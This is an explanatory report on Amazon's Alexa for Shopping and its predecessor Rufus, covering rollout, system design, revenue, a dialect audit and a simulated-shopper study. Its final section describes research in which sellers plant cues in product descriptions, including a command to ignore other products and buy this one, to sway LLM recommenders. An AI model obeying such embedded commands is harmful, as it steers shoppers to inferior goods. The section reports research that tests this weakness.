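# Alexa for Shopping: Amazon's replacement for the Rufus chatbot

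## What Amazon launched on May 13, 2026

Alexa for Shopping is an AI assistant in Amazon's online store. Customers type or speak to it in ordinary language. It answers questions about products, compares them, shows past prices, fills the shopping cart and, when told to, places some orders itself. Amazon announced it on May 13, 2026, as a merger of Rufus, the chatbot that had been in its store since 2024, and Alexa+, the newer version of the general assistant on Amazon's Echo speakers and screens.

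Amazon launched the assistant in the United States. The company said in its announcement that any customer signed in to an Amazon account can use it for free, without an Echo device, the Alexa app or a paid Prime membership. It is available in the Amazon Shopping app, on the website and on the Echo Show, an Echo with a screen. In the app, customers tap an Alexa icon in the bottom navigation bar or type a question into the main search bar. On a desktop computer, the assistant is at the top of the page. Echo Show owners also got the complete Amazon store on their device for the first time, which they can navigate by voice, touch or both.

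Amazon expected Alexa for Shopping to reach all US customers within about a week. Some people might have to restart the app or browser to see the change, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*. AI overviews, Amazon's name for short AI-written summaries at the top of search results and on product pages, were rolling out more slowly. They had reached "millions of customers" by May 13, and Amazon was still extending them to the rest. A guide that Amazon updated on October 29 has the same sentence about the overviews, so the rollout may still have been unfinished after five months, or Amazon may just not have updated the sentence.

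A customer who searches by keyword still gets a traditional page of results, as Retail Dive reported, and the assistant answers only when the customer asks a question. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, told the outlet that he expects AI to remain one way of shopping among several.

In one example from Amazon's announcement, a parent is using the phone app to look for a laptop for a child at college. The right one costs too much, so the parent asks Alexa for Shopping for a price alert. A few days later, the Echo speaker at home announces that the laptop has fallen to the target price, and the parent tells Alexa to buy it without having to explain which laptop.

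### Rufus, Alexa and Alexa+

Amazon launched Rufus, its first shopping chatbot of this kind, in February 2024. Customers used it in the shopping app and on the website to ask about products, compare them and find deals. Later it could also add goods to the cart and place certain orders. By Amazon's count, more than 300 million customers used it in 2025.

Amazon released Alexa in 2014 with the first Echo speaker, as a voice assistant for short household requests such as playing a song, setting a timer or turning on the lights. It announced Alexa+, a rebuilt version, in February 2025, according to T3's *Alexa Plus is now your personal shopper on Amazon too*. Alexa+ can hold longer conversations, research a topic, make reservations and help organise a family's calendar, and it is available through a website and a phone app as well as Echo devices.

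Alexa for Shopping does not do everything that Alexa+ does. According to Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping*, customers who ask it to set a timer or control the living-room lights may be sent to the Alexa app or Alexa.com. The same page describes the two as a single assistant that has one shared memory and is called Alexa for Shopping in Amazon's store.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

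Both Rufus and Alexa+ run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which lets it write fluent answers to new questions. Amazon said in 2025 that Rufus used Claude Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, along with Amazon's own Nova and a custom model built on knowledge of its store. Software called a router chose among them for each type of question.

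A model of this kind is trained on data up to some date, so it has no reliable record of a laptop's current price or whether the seller has any in stock. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which other software finds material relevant to the customer's question, such as the product listing, recent reviews or a magazine's buying guide, and supplies it to the model along with the question. The model then uses that material to write its answer. Amazon said that Rufus retrieved material from *The New York Times*, *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*, among other publications. Retrieval makes errors less likely, but the software can still fetch the wrong page, and the model can still misstate the right one. Amazon concedes on its help page that the assistant "may not always get things right".

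An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person as well as answering questions. The technical change is small. Some of the model's output goes to other software as a command, such as adding an item to the cart or placing an order, instead of going to the customer as text. The change matters more to the customer, because a mistake can now lead to an unwanted purchase. How much it matters depends on when the customer gives consent. In the laptop example, the software watches the price, but the parent still gives the order to buy. With Alexa for Shopping's Auto Buy function, the parent could have set a target price in advance, and the assistant would have bought the laptop once the price fell that far, without further approval. The assistant's Scheduled Actions fall between these two options. They notify the customer or add goods to the cart at set times or under set conditions. In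 one of Amazon's examples, the assistant adds a sunscreen to the cart if its price drops to $10 and the customer has not bought it in the past two months, but the customer still has to check out.

### How Amazon's store earns money

Amazon's store has three main sources of income. Suppose the laptop costs $600. If Amazon is the seller, it has bought the laptop from a supplier for less and earns the difference, minus the cost of storage and delivery. If the seller is an independent business, known as a third-party seller, Amazon takes a commission, which at a rate of 8 percent, for example, would be $48. Many of these sellers also pay Amazon to store, pack and ship their goods. Search results mix the two kinds of offer, as Amazon notes in a description of its app, and a hurried shopper may not notice who the seller is.

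Advertising is the third source of revenue. A laptop maker can pay to have its product shown more prominently, with a label marking it as sponsored. Amazon commonly charges by the click, so it earns money even when a shopper clicks on the laptop but doesn't buy it. Ads already appear in Amazon's conversational products. Amazon Ads, the company's advertising business, sells tiles that promote Prime Video titles when a customer asks Alexa+ what film to watch.

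A shopping assistant affects these sources of income differently. Amazon earns a margin or a commission on any sale in its store, whether the customer found the product through search or chat. But its advertising income depends on people seeing ads, and a chat answer that names two laptops has room for far fewer ads than a page of search results. Shopping agents run by other companies make the problem worse, because they can go through Amazon's pages and pick a product without a person seeing the sponsored ones. Amazon would still earn money on the sale, but advertisers would have less reason to pay for the space.

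### Renamed or replaced

Accounts differ on whether Amazon renamed Rufus or replaced it in May. Amazon has since added a line to the top of its 2025 description of the chatbot saying that Rufus "was renamed" on May 13, 2026. The October guide now dates the launch of Alexa for Shopping to February 2024, when Rufus came out, as if the two had always been one product. Axios, however, wrote that the new assistant "replaces" Rufus, and Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) used the word "supplants".

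A comparison of Amazon's description of Rufus in 2025 with its announcement of May 2026 mostly settles the matter.

| | Rufus, 2025 | Alexa for Shopping, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where customers find it | App and website | App, website and Echo Show |
| How they put a question | In the chatbot | In a chat window or, in the app, the main search bar |
| Price history | 30 and 90 days | Up to a year |
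| Personal information it uses | Shopping activity and details the customer has shared | The same, plus conversations with Alexa on other devices |
| Reordering past purchases | Yes | Yes |
| Buying at a target price | Yes, for Prime members | Yes |
| Products from other retailers | Yes | Yes |

Amazon dropped the Rufus name and the blue and orange icon that, according to Bloomberg Law, people had to click to open the chatbot. An Alexa icon and a chat window replaced them. Nearly all of Rufus's functions carried over. In September 2026, Amazon stated that over 350 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous twelve months. The name was about four months old at the time, so the total must include people who had only ever used Rufus.

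"Renamed" is therefore the better word for the chatbot in the store, and evidence about Rufus from before May still applies to its successor, allowing for later changes to the software. But the word leaves out that Alexa for Shopping can draw on what customers say to their Echo devices, which Rufus could not. In another of Amazon's examples, a customer discusses ideas for a school science fair with an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day the customer asks the shopping app for supplies for "my science fair project that we talked about" and gets a list for a volcano. Amazon's 2025 description of Rufus mentions no feature that could have produced that list from the request alone.

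Amazon also had a commercial reason for the new name. Brad Jashinsky, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Retail Dive that Alexa is a much better-known brand than Rufus. He expected the name and the assistant's place in the search bar to increase its use.

### Text messages and other countries

On November 6, 2026, Amazon began offering Alexa for Shopping by text message to a small group of invited US customers, with a broader launch to come "in the coming weeks". *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* (Coglianese, 2026), citing Reuters, said customers would be able to research products, follow price drops and have the assistant complete purchases. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026), an invited customer accepts Amazon's terms and links a phone number, and the assistant then appears as a contact named "Alexa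 Shopping". The customer can text requests to build a cart or send a photograph to find similar products. Preferences and earlier conversations carry over from the app, the website and Alexa devices.

Amazon planned to invite millions more. By November 17 it was offering $5 off a first order by text, according to *Alexa Shopping via Text Offer* (sarcasmogratis, 2026), a post on the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals. The discount shows that Amazon was trying to attract users by then, but not how many people could use the service.

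Meanwhile, Amazon had begun releasing the assistant abroad. In September, selected customers in the United Arab Emirates got a trial version that could research, suggest and compare products. Amazon left closer personalisation and the connection with Alexa devices for later. On November 12, it introduced the assistant in several countries at once. *Alexa für Shopping* (Hesse, 2026) reported that the assistant launched in Germany and Austria on the same terms as in the United States, free and with no need for a Prime membership or an Echo. In Japan, where Rufus was already running, Amazon changed its name the same day, as described in CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026). Japanese customers can see 30 or 90 days of price history, as they could with Rufus in 2025, but not a full year.

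Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in Canada as part of the same rollout, one week before Amazon Canada's Black Friday sale. Both products it merges were already available there, Rufus since 2024 and Alexa+ for all Canadians since June 2026. *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026), citing an email from the company, reports that the service is free on Amazon.ca and in the app, and that Amazon planned to bring it to every Canadian customer over the following week. It includes AI overviews, shopping guides, reordering from past purchases and a full year of price history.

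The Canadian version has fewer features than the American one, and most of the missing features act without the customer. It lacks Auto Buy, Scheduled Actions and purchases from other retailers' websites. The price alert from the laptop example was not ready either, and Amazon said only that it would follow in the coming weeks and months. Blake noted that Canadians who want price alerts typically use outside services such as CamelCamelCamel.

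## Rufus from 2024 to 2026: how it was built and how it did in tests

Amazon began testing Rufus on February 1, 2024, with a small group of US users of its phone app. They typed or spoke a question into the search bar, and a chat window opened at the bottom of the screen. Swiping the window down brought back the normal search results. Amazon said it would add more customers over the following weeks and warned that the technology "won't always get it exactly right".

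The first version of Rufus could explain what to look for in headphones, suggest things to buy for a round of golf in cold weather, or compare drip and pour-over coffee makers. It also answered questions about the product on the customer's screen. Axios' *Prompt* (2024), a hands-on article from March of that year, suggested that a chatbot with such a narrow purpose, trained on Amazon's products and reviews, might be less prone to hallucination, in which a language model presents false information as fact. Rufus still made such errors, however. When researchers later asked it about "Olde" TVs, a typo for the screen technology OLED, it replied that these sets are known for their vintage look.

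By September 18, 2024, Rufus was available to all US customers in the app and on desktop computers. Amazon said customers had already asked it tens of millions of questions. It could now look up orders, so customers could ask when their dog treats would arrive or when they last bought sunscreen. They opened it by tapping an icon in the app's navigation bar. In May 2026, Amazon put Alexa for Shopping in the search bar, where Rufus had been in its first test.

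By November 2025, Amazon had given Rufus account memory, which let it consider a customer's past shopping and stated preferences. If a customer had mentioned a dog that sheds, for example, Rufus would mention pet hair when asked about a robot vacuum cleaner. Amazon had also added price history, price alerts and automatic buying. iPhone users could photograph a handwritten shopping list and have Rufus put the items in the cart, or upload a picture of a stained rug and ask how to clean it. Amazon counted more than 50 technical upgrades and new features in all.

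### One question, from the search bar to the answer

One sample question in Amazon's launch announcement is "Is this jacket machine washable?", which a customer might ask while looking at a jacket in the app. Several programs process the question before an answer appears. Amazon described them in separate articles in 2024 and 2025, and it may have replaced some before it added others, so they may never have all run together.

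The question goes first to the query planner, a language model separate from the one that writes the answer. According to Amazon's *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, the planner identifies what the customer wants, whether the request is a few keywords or a full question, and helps guide retrieval. The answering model cannot start writing until the planner finishes, so Amazon limited the planner to 300 milliseconds during Prime Day 2024, its annual sale for Prime members.

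Amazon has not published the instructions for Rufus's planner, but in *REAPER*, Joshi, Sarwar and colleagues (2024) describe a planner they built at the company for "a conversational shopping assistant". They do not name Rufus, whose planner may differ. Their planner receives the customer's question and, if the customer is on a product page, the product's title and identification number. It then writes a short plan listing which tools to use, in what order and with what inputs. Each tool is a piece of software that does one job, such as searching the store or checking a delivery.

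For the jacket, the plan would probably have one step, looking up that product's washing instructions. Other questions need more steps. When a customer asks, "What time will my sheet pan arrive tomorrow?", the planner first calls a tool that turns "tomorrow" into a date, then one that searches that day's deliveries for a sheet pan.

The plan can depend on a single word or on the page the customer is viewing. A large language model can use its general training to answer how much memory "a Galaxy phone" has, but a question about "my Galaxy phone" requires a search of the customer's orders to find out which phone it is. "What is your favorite color" is small talk on the app's opening screen, but on the page of a T-shirt that comes in several colours, it is a question about the T-shirt, and the planner should send for reviews that mention colour.

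Joshi and colleagues took Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, and trained it further to write the whole plan for answering a question at once. They wanted to avoid two existing designs. In one, a large model stops to reason between lookups, which can add several seconds to a complicated question. In the other, a simple program sorts questions into fixed classes, which is fast but requires tens of thousands of example questions for every new source of information. The trained model chose the right sequence of tools 95 percent of the time and the right inputs 92 percent of the time. Without the extra training, it tended to make up steps. For instance, when asked whether the tread on a car tyre was between 0.15 and 0.25 inches deep, it looked up the depth and then added a comparison that was not part of its job.

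At 95 percent accuracy, the planner still chooses the wrong sequence for about one question in 20, and later steps may not correct the mistake. If it treats the jacket question as a product search, for example, the answering model gets a list of other jackets and no information about washing this one.

Once Rufus had a correct plan, it retrieved evidence. For a question about a specific product, it drew on the seller's listing, customer reviews, and questions and answers that customers had posted. It could also query the store's live databases. These sources can disagree, for example when a jacket is listed as washable but three reviewers report that theirs shrank. DEJAN's *Rufus*, a marketing blog article that collects Amazon's public statements about the system, notes that the company has not disclosed how it ranks one source against another.

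By November 2025, the software sent some of this evidence to the model automatically. If a customer asked about earlier purchases, for instance, it sent the order history along with the question. Amazon said this saved a step and made later errors less likely. In other cases, the model called a tool when it needed more information. One tool searched the web and cited what it found. Amazon reported "significantly reduced answer defects" from the web search, but gave no error rate from before or after.

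The router then picks the model that will write the answer. A small, fast model can handle easy questions, such as Amazon's example, "what is the wattage on this drill?", or the jacket question. A request for help planning a camping trip goes to a model that reasons better and can keep up a longer conversation. Amazon has not published the router's rules.

The chosen model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the app displays each piece as it arrives. The model also writes layout instructions, such as where to place a link. According to Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*, other software then fills in data from Amazon's internal systems, a step the company's engineers call hydration. The customer sees sentences mixed with product cards, which are small boxes with a picture, a price and a link. The price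 on a card should therefore come from Amazon's records rather than being generated by the model, although the text next to the card can still be wrong.

Automatic buying divided the work in a similar way. When a customer told Rufus to buy headphones at 30 percent off, the language model created a record of the request, and conventional software then watched the price and placed the order. The model could record the request incorrectly, but it did not reassess each day whether to buy.

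### From one custom model to several

Amazon started with its own language model because some of the models it could have bought did badly on its tests of shopping questions, and others were larger than it needed, which made them slower and more expensive to run. Amazon Science said that Amazon trained the model mainly on shopping data from the beginning, rather than training it on a broad collection of text and then adapting it, as companies do with most general models. The shopping data included the store's entire catalogue, customer reviews, and community questions and answers. Amazon also used public information from the web and controlled how much each source contributed.

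In August 2025, Amazon reported that the custom model had grown too big for the memory of a single machine, so engineers had split it across several. One machine received and scheduled customers' requests, and the others shared the calculations. Amazon paired machines that were physically close to each other to reduce the delay between them. The company credited the larger model with new shopping features and "significantly improved user engagement", again without a figure. Engagement is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a customer who gets a bad answer may well ask again.

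Training each new version of the custom model could take weeks or months, while other companies were releasing stronger general models at an increasing pace. Amazon turned to Bedrock, a service of its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that hosts models from several developers and lets software call them all in much the same way. By November 2025 Rufus was using Claude Sonnet and Nova through Bedrock alongside the custom model. Amazon said that Bedrock had made development more than six times as fast. The article also promotes Bedrock, which Amazon sells to other companies, and it does not explain how the team measured development speed.

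Amazon never said what share of questions went to each model. Two customers with different questions could get answers from different companies' models, and a test from early 2025 may have covered a version of Rufus that no longer existed by the end of the year.

Customers also helped train Rufus by rating answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they could add a comment. Amazon used these ratings for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more answers like those that scored well. This method suits questions where the customer can tell right away whether an answer is useful. It works less well for the jacket question, because the customer will probably rate the answer, if at all, before washing the jacket. Amazon also used a second language model to grade the accuracy of Rufus's answers, and it tracked response times and whether customers came back. None of the accuracy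 figures are public, according to DEJAN.

### Answering quickly enough

Amazon ran Rufus on Trainium and Inferentia, chips it designed itself, and used more than 80,000 of them across three regions for its Prime Day sale in 2024. That October, Amazon reported that the system had produced an average of 3 million tokens a minute and had started 99 percent of its answers in less than a second. Much of that speed came from displaying each word as soon as the model generated it, so customers could start reading before the full answer was ready, which can take several seconds.

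Another technique, continuous batching, reduced waiting. A machine handles several customers' requests together in a batch. In the older method, the whole batch had to finish before new requests could start, so a customer with a yes-or-no question might have to wait for someone else's long product comparison. With continuous batching, the software checks after every token whether a request has finished and, if so, starts the next one in its place.

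To meet the 300-millisecond limit, Amazon sped up the planner with a technique called parallel decoding. A language model normally makes one pass through its network for each token. Amazon added small layers to the planner that predict several tokens at once. The predictions form a tree of possible continuations, which the model checks together before it keeps the best combination. When the predictions are good, a single pass yields several tokens. Amazon said that parallel decoding doubled the planner's speed and halved its running costs.

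Amazon's figures for the scale of Rufus appear inconsistent. According to the article on parallel decoding, Rufus handled "millions of queries per minute" on Prime Day 2024. But the token rate Amazon published, 3 million a minute, is only enough for around 10,000 answers of 200 words. The query figure may refer to the busiest moments or include ordinary searches that passed through the planner without a written answer. The figures for the following year also conflict. AWS (2025) reported over 87,000 chips behind Rufus on Prime Day 2025, while a slide from Amazon (2026) lists more than 120,000. The slide also repeats the token rate, energy savings and cost savings that Amazon had published for 2024.

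According to that slide, running Rufus on Amazon's chips cost 4.5 times less than running it on graphics processors, the chips most AI companies use. Amazon rents out its own chips through AWS, so it benefits if they compare well, and it did not publish enough detail for anyone else to check the figure. The response times are more believable, since customers could have noticed if answers were slow to start.

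### An audit of Rufus in six kinds of English

In its engineering articles, Amazon wrote a lot about Rufus's speed but almost nothing about how often Rufus was right. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, in which Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke of Cornell University examined whether Rufus served customers equally well when they asked the same thing in different dialects. They published their results in June 2025, when Amazon was still describing Rufus as a product of its custom model.

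The researchers began with example questions that Amazon had published, including the one about the jacket. When a question referred to a particular product, they searched for that type of product and chose one at random from the first page of results. They kept each original question as the Standard American English version and used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite it in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules that linguists have recorded for each dialect. Speakers of all these dialects except Singaporean English checked its output when it was developed.

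Few people type perfect sentences into a shopping app, so the researchers also made each version less formal in stages. They put everything in lower case, then removed the punctuation, then added typos. This gave them 720 prompts from 30 questions in six dialects and four levels of formality. They typed all of them into the Amazon app by hand from a new account and cleared the chat history each time. They entered each prompt once because Rufus had given the same reply when they repeated a prompt.

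Harvey and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. A response was "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or replied that it had no access to the information, and "incorrect" if it was factually wrong. An answer to a question about a product passed if it pointed to relevant text on the product page. That standard is lenient, because the text could itself be wrong.

Rufus answered incorrectly more often when questions were in African American, Indian or Singaporean English than in Standard American English. It was also unsure more often in Indian and Singaporean English. Each of these differences was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Typos worsened Rufus's answers, especially for questions in the other dialects rather than Standard American English.

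Rufus did much worse when product questions left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. The question about the jacket, for example, becomes "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus answered 6 of 108 questions (6 percent) incorrectly when they included the verb, but failed on 25 of 36 (69 percent) when it was missing. In those 25 cases, it searched for other products instead of answering the question.

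The researchers could not establish why, since they saw only Rufus's replies. The fault may plausibly lie in the query planner, whose job includes telling questions from keyword searches. A customer looking for a washable jacket might type something close to "jacket machine washable", so the word "this" is the main sign that the customer means the product on the screen. If that is the cause, the problem should be fairly easy to fix. Harvey and colleagues thought that service for people who write in these dialects "could improve dramatically" if Amazon trained Rufus on common patterns of this kind.

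The 69 percent figure comes from a narrow sample, since the 144 product prompts are only six questions, each in 24 versions. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain such a large gap, though, because Rufus did well on the same questions when the verb was included. A more serious limitation is that a program wrote the dialect versions. Real people mix dialects, use different vocabulary and may rephrase a question when a chatbot fails to understand it. Harvey and colleagues present their results as evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, not against the people who speak it.

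The method also treated the dialects unevenly. Multi-VALUE has relatively few rules for Chicano English, and many prompts in that dialect came out identical to the originals. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how well Rufus serves speakers of Chicano English. Multi-VALUE changed some Appalachian English prompts so much that they no longer seemed to mean the same thing, and the researchers generated replacements.

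To spare other auditors from typing prompts into Rufus by hand, they also built an imitation of it from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether to express uncertainty, though two systems that rarely express uncertainty will agree on most prompts anyway. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product data, so it could not reproduce the test of correctness, which had produced the most striking result.

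Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit on Rufus, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried it on Alexa for Shopping. Alexa for Shopping may do better, since Amazon added Claude Sonnet and Nova to the system after the audit. But it may not, because a stronger model at the end of the chain cannot help if the planner has already sent the question to product search. A customer can check one case by opening any jacket on Amazon and asking a question about it without the word "is".

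### Forty shoppers and their simulated twins

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had people shop with Rufus and then had language models imitate those people. They wanted to find out whether companies could test shopping assistants on simulated customers, who are cheaper and faster to recruit than real ones. They also collected some of the few independent observations of people using Rufus.

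Forty people in the United States completed the study. Half of the tasks were practical and half depended more on taste. One group looked for a $400 monitor with the highest possible resolution and a $200 outfit for a summer wedding with a green theme. The other looked for an $800 office chair and a $200 waterproof hiking jacket. Participants had to use Rufus and put their choice in the cart. A browser extension recorded what they clicked and typed, and occasionally asked them why.

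Before shopping, each participant filled in a long questionnaire about income, habits, personality and taste. The researchers turned the answers into a written description and instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to behave as the person described. The model then carried out the same tasks on Amazon's website, reading a simplified version of each page and choosing from a small set of actions such as clicking and typing. The researchers call these simulated shoppers digital twins.

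| Average per shopping session | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Characters in all messages | 120 | 218 |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Satisfaction with the product, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.97 |

Participants spent about six minutes on each task, sent Rufus one or two messages and rarely looked at more than one or two of its recommendations. All of them found something to put in the cart, and most were pleased with it. One compared Rufus to a personal shopper. The study had no group that shopped without Rufus, so there is no way to tell whether the same people would have been just as happy with ordinary search. Participants also did not have to pay for items such as an $800 chair, which may have made them easier to satisfy.

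Two participants complained that Rufus got their gender wrong. One was frustrated that it began by offering men's clothing, and the other, who was looking for the wedding outfit, was treated as a woman. Several missed being able to see many products side by side, as they could on a page of search results. Better models would not fix this problem, because it comes from the chat format itself.

The twins only roughly resembled the people. They sent a similar number of messages and usually opened by naming the product and the budget, but then looked at more products and asked more follow-up questions. The similarity between a person's sequence of actions and their twin's averaged only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two chose the same product in only 1.3 percent of sessions. One person, for example, picked an LG monitor, while their twin picked one made by MSI.

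Sun and colleagues put more emphasis on how well the twins matched their human counterparts on whether to buy at all, where they scored 0.9 out of 1. A high score was easy to get because every participant chose something, so a program that always bought the first product it saw would have matched them perfectly.

The twins also rarely reported frustration, a worse defect for anyone who wants to improve a shopping assistant. They praised Rufus for its efficiency and tidy categories, while people doing the same tasks ran into the mistakes about gender. A company that tested only with simulated customers like these could have missed those mistakes. Sun and colleagues recommend using such simulations for early hints and keeping real people in the process.

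The study doesn't establish whether people preferred Rufus to Amazon's ordinary search, because its introduction reports a stronger preference for Rufus among the twins, while its detailed results report a stronger one among the people. The participants also used Rufus in 2025, before it became Alexa for Shopping, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the same comparison on the newer assistant. A new test could usefully start with the mistakes about gender, because Alexa for Shopping can draw on more of what a customer has told Amazon. That might prevent such mistakes, or it might carry a wrong assumption from the Echo to the store.

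## AI answers in the Amazon search bar

Customers had to tap an icon and open the Rufus chatbot to get an answer. Alexa for Shopping can also answer questions in the ordinary search bar, so customers now get AI answers without looking for them. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst who tracks Amazon, called the change "a graduation party for Rufus". According to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*, the new assistant looked very similar to Rufus in practice, and Amazon had already been testing or gradually releasing most of its features.

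Accounts differ on where the search bar gives AI answers. Amazon mentions only the phone app in its May announcement and October guide. Bloomberg also included the website, as did Engadget's *Amazon made a version of Alexa just for shopping*. Amazon's customer service has acknowledged that US customers cannot turn the assistant off, according to *Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix* (2026), an article from Le Recul, a French site that checks claims about AI products.

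### Three searches

A search for "toilet paper" still brings up the usual list of brands to scroll through, as Tuohy reported in *Alexa is moving into Amazon.com* (2026). In the app, an AI overview may appear above the list.

Typing "What's a good skincare routine for men?" into the Amazon search bar brings up a written answer. An illustration in Amazon's guide shows a similar request, for help with a unicorn-themed birthday party, answered with a detailed plan and product recommendations. The skincare answer presumably has a similar format, with a few steps and a product for each.

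The answer sometimes appears alongside the list of results. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, gave Tuohy the example of a search for the best headphones for travel. Amazon sorts the results by features that matter to travellers, and the assistant adds its answer on the same page, along with product comparisons and customer review summaries.

To answer an order inquiry such as "When did I last order AA batteries?", the assistant looks up the date in the customer's past orders. The question has one correct answer, which the customer can check in the list of orders. A recommended skincare routine is harder to check, because someone who asks for one probably doesn't know enough about skincare to recognise bad advice.

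### How Amazon sorts the searches

Amazon has published little about how its software selects which searches get an AI answer. Its announcement says only that the search bar "recognizes when you're asking a question". Rausch told Bloomberg that the result depends on how the customer structures the search. For example, a request to compare espresso machines gets an AI answer, while "pants" or "bananas" leads straight to product listings.

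The software must look for more than question marks and words such as "what" and "how". Amazon's examples of searches that the assistant answers include "Compare Kindles", "Breville Barista Express vs Pro" and "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher", none of which is phrased as a question. Rufus's query planner separated keywords from full questions, and Amazon may use something similar in the search bar, but it has not confirmed this. It also has not said whether the assistant would answer a search such as "quiet blender for small kitchen".

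The software can mistake a product search for a question, which makes the customer scroll past unwanted text, or mistake a question for a product search, which gives the customer a list of products and no answer. In the Cornell audit, Rufus mistook questions for product searches when they left out the word "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Someone who had opened Rufus was likely to be asking a question, but people mostly type keywords into a search bar, so the software has less reason to expect a question there and could make this mistake more often. Amazon has not published how often the software misclassifies searches or what share of searches get an AI answer.

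### Overviews, comparisons and guides

The assistant also summarises and compares products in several places outside the chat window. Amazon is more specific about the sources for some of these features than for others.

| Feature | How the customer gets it | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of a product category | Appears above search results in the app | Amazon's announcement names no sources |
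| Overview of one product | Appears on the product's page | Amazon's announcement names no sources |
| Comparison of chosen products | Select several in the search results | Features, prices and reviews |
| Comparison with similar products | Tap "Compare with Similar" on a product's page | Amazon's guide names no sources |
| Custom shopping guide | Ask about a large purchase or an unfamiliar type of product | Features, prices and reviews from Amazon and the web, plus the customer's priorities |
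| "Why you might like this" | Tap it on some product pages | The customer's shopping preferences |

Before the customer starts browsing, the category overview explains what to look for. In Rausch's headphone example, the overviews came from customer reviews, but Amazon hasn't said whether that is true of all of them.

These features differ in how much they let Amazon shape the customer's choice. When a customer selects three pairs of boots and asks for a comparison, the assistant only has to list facts such as weight and waterproofing. With "Compare with Similar", Amazon's software picks the competing products. With a custom guide, it also helps set the criteria for choosing. A beginner who asks "What should I consider when shopping for a surfboard?" may accept both the criteria and the boards that the guide suggests.

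Summaries can also hide disagreement among reviewers. *Retrieval-augmented generation must move beyond factual grounding to represent diverse opinions* (Aduri, 2026), a position paper on Amazon's research site, argues that systems that retrieve material before answering tend to be designed as if each question had a correct answer. They try to reduce uncertainty about the facts and neglect cases where people have different opinions. The argument is about retrieval systems in general, but it also applies to product reviews. If people with narrow feet love a running shoe and people with wide feet return it, an overview that calls the shoe "comfortable" may reflect the majority and still mislead many buyers.

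### A few products or a full page

At first, Rufus answered with links to search results. By November 2024, it was showing five specific products that customers could buy in two clicks, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon’s Shopping AI Is Confident and Wrong*. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's AI shopping assistant Rufus is often wrong* reported that in tests Rufus regularly made errors, failed to recommend the products requested, and sometimes recommended nothing. It also reported that Amazon sellers were raising concerns about the chatbot.

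Sellers whose products rank lower have reason to worry about short AI answers. Some customers scroll to the fifteenth product on a results page, but an answer with five products leaves it out. Customers may not realise that anything is missing, because a short list of recommendations looks like the result of searching everything available. Sellers can pay for a place in some of the assistant's features, but that is little help to those who used to be found for free.

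Rausch told Bloomberg that customers have many other places to shop and that Amazon will benefit if it makes shopping easier. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that AI shopping creates "multiple opportunities to surface relevant products to customers", according to Modern Retail. He said many of those products would be organic, meaning that nobody had paid for their position. Customers who dislike the first five suggestions can ask for cheaper ones or a different style, and each new answer can include products from other sellers.

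Amazon could also argue that without AI answers in its search bar, shoppers may ask another company's chatbot instead of using the old results page. GeekWire reported that people increasingly turn to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for shopping advice, and that Amazon wants to keep both the research and the purchase on its own platforms. Those chatbots also name only a few products, and they may send the customer to another store. A company that sells mainly on Amazon could lose more from that than from a short answer in Amazon's search bar.

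There is little independent evidence on which side is right. In the 2025 study, people who shopped with Rufus rarely looked at more than one or two of its recommendations. This suggests that many shoppers are happy with a short list, but several participants missed having the full page of results.

In the most direct count since the launch, the analytics company SmartScout asked Amazon's assistant about eight product categories on November 9, 2026. Le Recul reported that the assistant named 13 of the 24 best-selling brands, the same number as ChatGPT and more than Gemini. The sample is small, SmartScout has a commercial interest in the subject, and the same question may not produce the same brands on another day. Leaving out 11 leading brands could mean the assistant failed to find good products, or it could have made room for smaller sellers who deserved a place. Determining which would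 require knowing what the assistant recommended instead and whether those products suited the request.

### How irrelevant cues sway language models

If an answer has room for only a few products, how the model picks them matters a lot. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller could influence the choice by adding a few words to a product description. The study used general language models, not Rufus or Alexa for Shopping.

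The researchers prepared 200 shopping cases from a public dataset. In each case the model received a request and five products. One product met every requirement, such as brand, material and colour, while the other four each missed one less important requirement. The model first chose from the plain descriptions. The researchers then added a cue to one of the four inferior products and had the model choose again.

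The cues included a claim that the product had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month, a false attribution to a prestigious brand, an announcement of a flash sale or a warning that only one was left, and a command to ignore the other products and buy this one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the right product before and after the researchers added a cue.

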